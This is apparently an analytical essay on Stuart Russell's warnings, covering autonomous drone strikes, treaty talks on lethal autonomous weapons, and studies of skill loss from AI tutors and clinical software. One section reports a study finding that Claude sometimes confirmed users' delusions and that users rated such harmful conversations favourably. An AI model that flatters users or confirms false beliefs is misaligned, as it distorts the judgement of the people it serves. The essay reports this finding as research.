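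Turkey denied the story. The EurAsian Times quotes the chief executive of STM, the state-owned company that makes the drone, as saying that an operator has to press a button. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Neither man was neutral, since the panel had accused Turkey of breaking the embargo, partly by supplying the Kargu-2. But the panel did not publish evidence that would prove them wrong.

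Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, confirms in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the drone can work under manual control or autonomously. He thinks the important legal question is whether the weapon could recognise people it must not attack, rather than whether this was the first killing by a robot. Haftar's troops were retreating, and some may have been wounded or trying to surrender. A machine that identifies targets by their weapons might spare a soldier who throws away his rifle but kill one too badly injured to do so.

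### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have used software that steers a drone into a target that a pilot has already picked. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) described this in January as a growing practice on both sides. Two reports from the summer of 2026 describe greater autonomy.

In June, New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. He said soldiers sent ten small drones to the front, with no connection to a pilot, to destroy whatever they found there. Tom's Hardware reports that people then flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

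If this is true, machines chose people as targets and killed them. But the claim comes from one man, a drone developer speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. Chasiv Yar was among the most contested places on the front, so other weapons might have killed the soldiers before the inspection. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako notes that official policy forbids using AI in the final stage of an interception. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the test a one-off.

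The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Near the end of the flight, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall instead.

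Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the drones, only an Nvidia minicomputer of a kind that students and hobbyists buy for a few hundred dollars. Its data was unencrypted, and the investigators say it showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed similar debris, and Nvidia confirmed what the part was. That confirmation supports the account of the hardware, but the claims about what the software did come only from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the data.

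The headline of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) overstates the drone's autonomy, because people had chosen the petrol station as the target. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool". The drone did not select its victims either. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building near the station, and the people who died were close to the explosion. The drone would not count as an autonomous weapon under the definition in *Human Compatible*, which covers only weapons that hunt people, but it probably would under the broader definition in Russell's 2022 essay.

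Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, acknowledged in July that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system.

### Sudan, Gaza and Iran

Drones have killed many civilians in Sudan's civil war, but the best-known attacks did not depend on autonomy. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher killed more than 70 people. Witnesses and aid workers blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group besieging the city, and press reports gave no indication that a machine had chosen the target. When the group captured El Fasher the following month, its fighters massacred thousands of people, largely with ordinary guns. Russell argues that autonomous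 weapons would free a killer from having to recruit helpers, but the commanders in El Fasher already had enough fighters willing to kill on that scale.

The most detailed reports from Gaza concern software that suggests targets to people. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, even though they knew that about one in ten names was a mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its systems only help analysts.

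On those figures, one officer could approve the entire list in

37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours,

or just over five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person makes the decision and other soldiers carry out the attack. But it removes much of the labour of choosing victims, and a treaty that required only a human signature would allow it.

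Mako describes AI targeting in the war with Iran similarly. Software may find, identify or rank targets for American forces, but a person keeps the authority to attack.

### How much of the forecast has come true

| Part of Russell's forecast | Record up to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cheap small drones in very large numbers | Common in Ukraine, mostly with pilots or preset targets |
| Software that picks the final target | Good physical evidence from Zaporizhzhia |
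| Drones that hunt people without an operator | One unconfirmed Ukrainian claim; possible in Libya |
| Selection of victims by face, ethnicity or religion | No established case |
| A few people launching thousands of autonomous drones | No established case; the claimed Ukrainian test used ten |
| Autonomous swarms in the hands of terrorists | No established case |

Russell was right that the technology was close. He had allowed two years for a wartime programme, and the claimed test came only a little more than two years into the war in Ukraine. The Russian drone used a part that anyone can buy.

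Russell was less right about why armies would want autonomous weapons. *Human Compatible* emphasises attacks on a chosen population, whereas in Ukraine the pressure to automate comes from ordinary fighting. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets. An army that automates for these reasons may end up with a large stock of weapons that need no pilots, even if it never planned a massacre. This partly answers Scharre's doubt about why a government would build such a stock.

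The lack of a mass attack so far is weak evidence that one won't happen. Armies have had the means for only a few years, and a drone that hits a wall while flying to a propane tank is not ready to pick out one ethnic group in a crowd. Nobody yet knows how a city's defences would cope with thousands of autonomous drones at once.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016 and agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In 2023, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts, they asked the experts to draft the elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", so that drafting could start before states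 decided whether the instrument would be legally binding.

The group's Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it after each session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported using the experts' work as a basis.

When the experts finished in September 2026, they all accepted a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target with force without intervention by a person operating it. They also agreed that human control and judgement are needed, but allowed that control to be indirect, through measures taken before the weapon is used. A commander who limits a drone to one district for ten minutes could therefore claim to control it even though it chooses whom to attack there. The Russians who picked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia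 could try the same defence, though deliberately attacking a civilian petrol station is generally illegal with any weapon.

Meanwhile, the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year. Its First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, votes on each resolution first, and the full assembly votes some weeks later.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
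|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The committee's figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) and from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), both by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the last vote. The number of votes in favour varied mostly because the number of states taking part did. In every vote, 90 to 93 per cent of those states voted yes.

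The resolutions were easy to vote for because they impose no limits on weapons. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, the next arranged talks in New York open to every state, and the third urged the CCW to finish its draft with a view to future negotiations.

### Where the main states stand

Russia has opposed new rules most consistently. It voted against the 2023 resolution, as did India and Belarus, while China, Israel and Iran abstained. India has maintained that the subject belongs in the CCW, where it has a veto. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban, but the definition of unacceptable weapons it proposed in 2022 covers only those that nobody can stop once they are running. A ban based on that definition would still allow most of the weapons that worry Russell.

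The United States requires its own forces to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard for commanders that doesn't forbid any type of weapon. The country has become more hostile to UN discussions of military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in November 2025 both countries opposed two other resolutions. One, on military AI as a whole, passed by 166 votes to 5. The other, on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, had less support and passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

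Ukraine has supported resolutions that emphasise the human role in using weapons, while testing weapons that operate without human involvement. A country under invasion has reason to want rules that apply to every country, but not to follow them if others don't.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. By the middle of the week, 98 states wanted binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

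The 98 could not outvote the rest, because the CCW takes decisions by consensus and has 128 parties. Even if each of them independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28 per cent.

In reality a few states were firmly opposed, so the chance was far lower.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed up to the last night of the talks. Most states began the week supporting a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were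 gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold favours a treaty and blames both the United States and Russia, but the late objections he describes in detail are Russian. He criticises the United States in more general terms, saying it had been chipping away at the text with Russia, as in September, when he thinks the experts' report was badly weakened.

The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, was more positive. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says the coming two years should establish which weapons existing law already forbids and which lawful ones states could regulate. Campaigners called the mandate watered-down, and Tegmark, who had tried to broker a compromise at his house in 2019, called it "an empty agreement". States have at least committed to producing a text, which the experts'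 earlier mandate did not require, but any of them can still stop it from becoming law.

Opponents of a ban think this matters less than campaigners suppose. Mako argued before the conference that adversaries would ignore or evade a binding ban, and that the United States should instead promote international standards for testing and accountability. Nasu thinks a weapons treaty works only when states share an interest in it and the weapon's drawbacks for them outweigh its benefits.

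The record of other treaties partly supports Nasu. States frustrated with the CCW went outside it to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. Yet most countries remain in it, and production and trade in mines fell sharply after 1997. Løvold recommends that states also negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. Such a treaty could limit the number of countries that make and export these weapons, but it would not bind Russia, whose drone killed the three people in Zaporizhzhia.

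### What opinion polls can show

Campaigners also appeal to public opinion. In late 2018 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries on behalf of the campaign against killer robots, and found that 61 per cent opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 22 per cent favoured it. Two years later it polled 28 countries and found 62 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour. The two polls covered different sets of countries, so the one-point change is not evidence that opinion shifted.

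Two-thirds of the opponents of autonomous weapons polled in 2018 said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Russell finds this argument obvious but doubts it will move governments. The polls suggest he is right about its appeal to the public, including in some countries that resist a treaty. More than half of the people Ipsos questioned in Russia, China and the United States opposed the weapons.

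These answers may change in wartime, however. In survey experiments published in 2016 by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. Both Ipsos polls came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which gave many people these reasons to change their minds. Ipsos also surveyed people online, and its respondents in poorer countries are usually richer, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The polls measure first reactions to an unfamiliar weapon and are weak evidence of whether voters would punish a government for buying it.

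### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the most concrete attempt to restrict autonomous weapons in 2026 came from a supplier, the AI company Anthropic. It asked the Pentagon to promise not to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military contracts.

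Anthropic's objection was narrower than Russell's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. More reliable AI would remove that objection but make Russell's argument about scale more pressing.

Two federal courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a new hearing on 13 October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith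 Freehills Kramer, November 2026). The law firm explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, since no army wants to depend on software that its manufacturer could change or restrict during a war. But it would also apply to almost any safeguard that a company controls. The Pentagon could object to Russell's proposed security lock on AI chips for the same reason. Anthropic's terms also wouldn't have prevented the attack in Zaporizhzhia, because a drone that looks for propane tanks doesn't need a model as powerful as Claude.

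## Experiments, clinic records and surveys on lost skills

Lost skills are much easier to study than autonomous weapons because researchers can give people an AI system, take it away and test what they can still do without it. Since 2021 they have done this with doctors, schoolchildren and programmers.

Russell's warning about enfeeblement combines several claims that need different evidence. People may learn less when a machine helps them, get worse at things they were trained to do well, hand their decisions to machines, or stop wanting to learn. There is now some evidence on each. Russell also expects the loss to pass from one generation to the next and to be very hard to reverse, which nobody can test yet. The longest study discussed here ran for less than four years. All the studies looked at individuals, so they can't show whether a whole society has lost control of the machines it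 depends on.

### Pupils who could ask for the answer

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the first claim on nearly 1,000 pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The trial took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms of one large Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some classes practised with a plain version of GPT-4 that worked like ChatGPT. Others used a guarded version instructed to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their books and notes. Then everyone took an exam without AI.

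The working-paper version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reported that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the guarded tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot did 17 per cent worse than pupils without AI. Those who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as the pupils without AI.

Suppose a pupil without AI would score 30 out of 100 both in practice and on the exam. With the plain chatbot, she would score 44 in practice and 25 on the exam. With the guarded tutor, she would score 68 in practice and about 30 on the exam. The guarded tutor prevented the drop in exam scores, but its larger gain in practice did not carry over to the exam, where pupils had to work alone.

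Knowledge at Wharton adds that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they could learn with it. This supports Russell's worry, because someone who doesn't notice they are losing a skill has no reason to stop using AI.

Adults can miss out on learning in the same way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. On a quiz straight afterwards, those who had been given an AI assistant for the tasks averaged 50 per cent, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The assistant didn't make the programmers significantly faster either. Those who left all the work to it learned least, while those who asked it to explain things did much better. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been better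 learners anyway.

A similarly small study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), got far more press. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

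This is decent evidence that people remember little of a text they didn't compose, but weak evidence of lasting harm. Only 18 people came back for the last session, in which nine former ChatGPT users had to write without it. Any tool that saves mental effort should reduce brain activity during use, and that doesn't tell us what people can do later. The Turkish exam measured later performance directly, and on many more people.

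### Why some tutors helped

Later trials tested AI in ordinary courses. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's tutor in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and most tests were supervised paper exams. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied struggling pupils in Tennessee over two years. The pupils practised on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and could consult Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers.

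| Learners | Role of the AI | Effect on results (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone | Part of lessons that a teacher led | +0.26 |
| Students at 19 universities | Tools that instructors designed for the course | +0.32 |
| Pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Optional coach during practice | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and a gain of 0.06 to about the 52nd.

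The two clear gains came where teachers planned how students would use the AI. In Tennessee the tutor helped only when pupils asked, and they seldom did. Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils largely stopped using it when it withheld answers, and that the gains resembled those from Khan Academy without any AI. "The issue is that most students don't use it [as a good tutor]," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme that students were supposed to use for an hour a week, but they used it for about two minutes in one district and five in another.

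Guardrails therefore have a drawback that the Turkish trial could not measure, because its pupils used the tutor in scheduled sessions. A tutor that refuses to give answers protects learning only if pupils keep using it and don't open another chatbot that will do their homework.

These comparisons between trials are rough because the pupils, subjects and tools differed. Google also tested its own product, although the researchers registered their plan in advance. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* reports that pupils tried to understand the material in over 90 per cent of conversations, which fits the idea that supervision matters. But the stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and the rest.

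Withholding answers isn't always necessary. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study a textbook for an exam and paid them for good results. Students with an AI tutor learned more than those with only the textbook, and they learned more with free access to the tutor than when they had to read by themselves first. The payment gave these students a reason to use the tutor for learning. The Hechinger Report similarly cautions that students in a Taiwanese trial may have been unusually keen, since they had volunteered for an optional programming course.

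A good tutor may also look inefficient to a school that counts completed exercises. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* covered more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. Those with AI support progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they answered more accurately.

This evidence also bears indirectly on whether people could regain lost skills. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. A society that had lost its teachers might therefore still be able to learn from AI tutors. However, people might not use them, as the Tennessee pupils had a tutor one click away and mostly ignored it.

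### Doctors with the software switched off

The best-known evidence that trained people can lose a skill, rather than fail to learn it in the first place, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that installed software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics then used the software for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

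Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

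Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI, but the study's design can't establish this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that nobody randomised the doctors, and that a trend over time, the season or a change in patients could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. They had no comparison group of doctors who went through the same winter without the software, which would have been the best check on the other explanations.

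The doctors also found as many *advanced* adenomas as before, about 6 per 100 examinations. They detected cancer in six patients before they began using the software and in eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but any loss seems to have mostly affected less dangerous growths.

Whether such a loss harms patients overall depends on how often the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic gains those 8.1 points whenever the software is on and loses 6 points whenever it is off. It breaks even when the share of examinations with AI, *s*, satisfies

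8.1*s* = 6(1 − *s*),

which makes *s* about 43 per cent. A clinic that uses the software more often than that finds more adenomas than it used to, even though its doctors have got worse. This is Russell's problem on a small scale, because losing the skill costs little until the machine becomes unavailable.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger.

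| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, who are most like those in Poland, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent but just excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues' results therefore make a big loss less likely but don't rule out a small one.

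The two results may both be right. The Norwegian measure excluded the smallest polyps, which are the easiest to miss if a doctor has become less watchful. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI, which may have given them time to readjust, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues followed their doctors for only three months after the software arrived, which is too short to show whether they would recover. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result reassuring.

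In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned off much of the automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments. These problems are closer to Russell's concern than a loss of dexterity would be, because people who supervise machines need to understand what is happening.

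### Letting the machine decide

People can also hand over decisions they are still able to make. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call this "cognitive surrender". For a 2026 working paper, they gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that they had set up to give some wrong answers. When the assistant was right, people with it did better than people without it, and when it was wrong they did worse, so many must have accepted its answers without checking them.

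Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something similar in real use. The team, which included Sharma and McCain, then at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. In severe cases of handing over judgement, a person left many decisions to Claude across different parts of life, and some people asked it whether to shower or eat first.

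The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion, which occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

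These rates don't show how many people are affected, because a few vulnerable people may account for many of the cases. If severe distortion of reality occurred at random, someone who started three conversations a day would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one case within a year, but it almost certainly doesn't occur at random. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, even at a low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases daily.

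Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and came back to complain that the words weren't their own.

This is awkward for any company that trains its models on ratings. Russell also wants machines to learn from human behaviour, which includes giving a thumbs-up. But he defines preferences over whole lives, so the machines he proposes would have to treat a quick rating as weak evidence of what a person wants. Current methods don't reliably do this. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for this kind of harm.

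The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but a change in who leaves ratings may explain it.

None of this measures lost skill. Sharma and colleagues deliberately treat deskilling as a separate issue, and say that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost any power over her life. A person who lets Claude write a difficult letter may still be able to write one herself. Finding out would require testing regular users without the assistant, as the Turkish researchers tested their pupils.

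### Young mathematicians and the motive to learn

Russell's argument depends most on the claim that people will stop wanting to learn. Mathematics is a good place to look for signs of this because in 2026 AI began to solve problems that young researchers had expected to build careers on. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

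Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) gives further figures from the survey's charts. Only 9 per cent had become more likely to stay. Because of AI, 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research and 10 per cent felt more motivated. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81 per cent had considered changing their plans, but only 8 per cent had decided to.

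Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They spread it through mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Opinions may also have changed since the survey, because almost all the replies came in before OpenAI released more than 700 AI solutions to open problems on 6 October, and every reply came in before the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

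The survey supports only part of what Russell claims. It asked about jobs and research, and about 76 per cent expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent academic post, which is a good reason to change careers even for someone who loves mathematics. In the terms of the commons argument, this shows that the private reward for learning is falling, but not that people no longer enjoy learning. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, reports that respondents most often chose deep understanding and beauty as their reasons for doing mathematics, with problem-solving third.

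An AI proof can still offer understanding and beauty. Yet DeepTech reports that more than half of respondents wouldn't want a mathematical career if the main creative task became "proof digestion", working out and explaining existing proofs. Many apparently want to find the understanding for themselves. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which you can cross safely without touching the rock in the valley. Russell makes much the same point with his example of reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter.

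Some of the written answers are about passing on knowledge, which Russell fears will stop. One mathematician's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed, and the older student then became a mentor. AI could now do that calculation. DeepTech also mentions a doctoral student who took questions to an adviser and was often told to ask AI. Another respondent had begun letting AI explain difficult arguments instead of struggling through them, and each time found it harder to go back to reading alone. These individual stories can't show how common the problem is or what the next generation of mathematicians will know.

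One doctoral student avoids AI altogether to protect the ability to solve problems, but has seen students who use it publish more and perhaps become more attractive to employers. This is the commons problem in practice, since the student alone bears the disadvantages of learning slowly. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) suggests that departments rely less on papers when they hire and more on talks, discussion and mentoring, and that graduate students take oral examinations. These changes wouldn't require a Spartan culture. It is hard to pass an oral examination on a proof you don't understand, so the student who learned slowly would have an advantage again.
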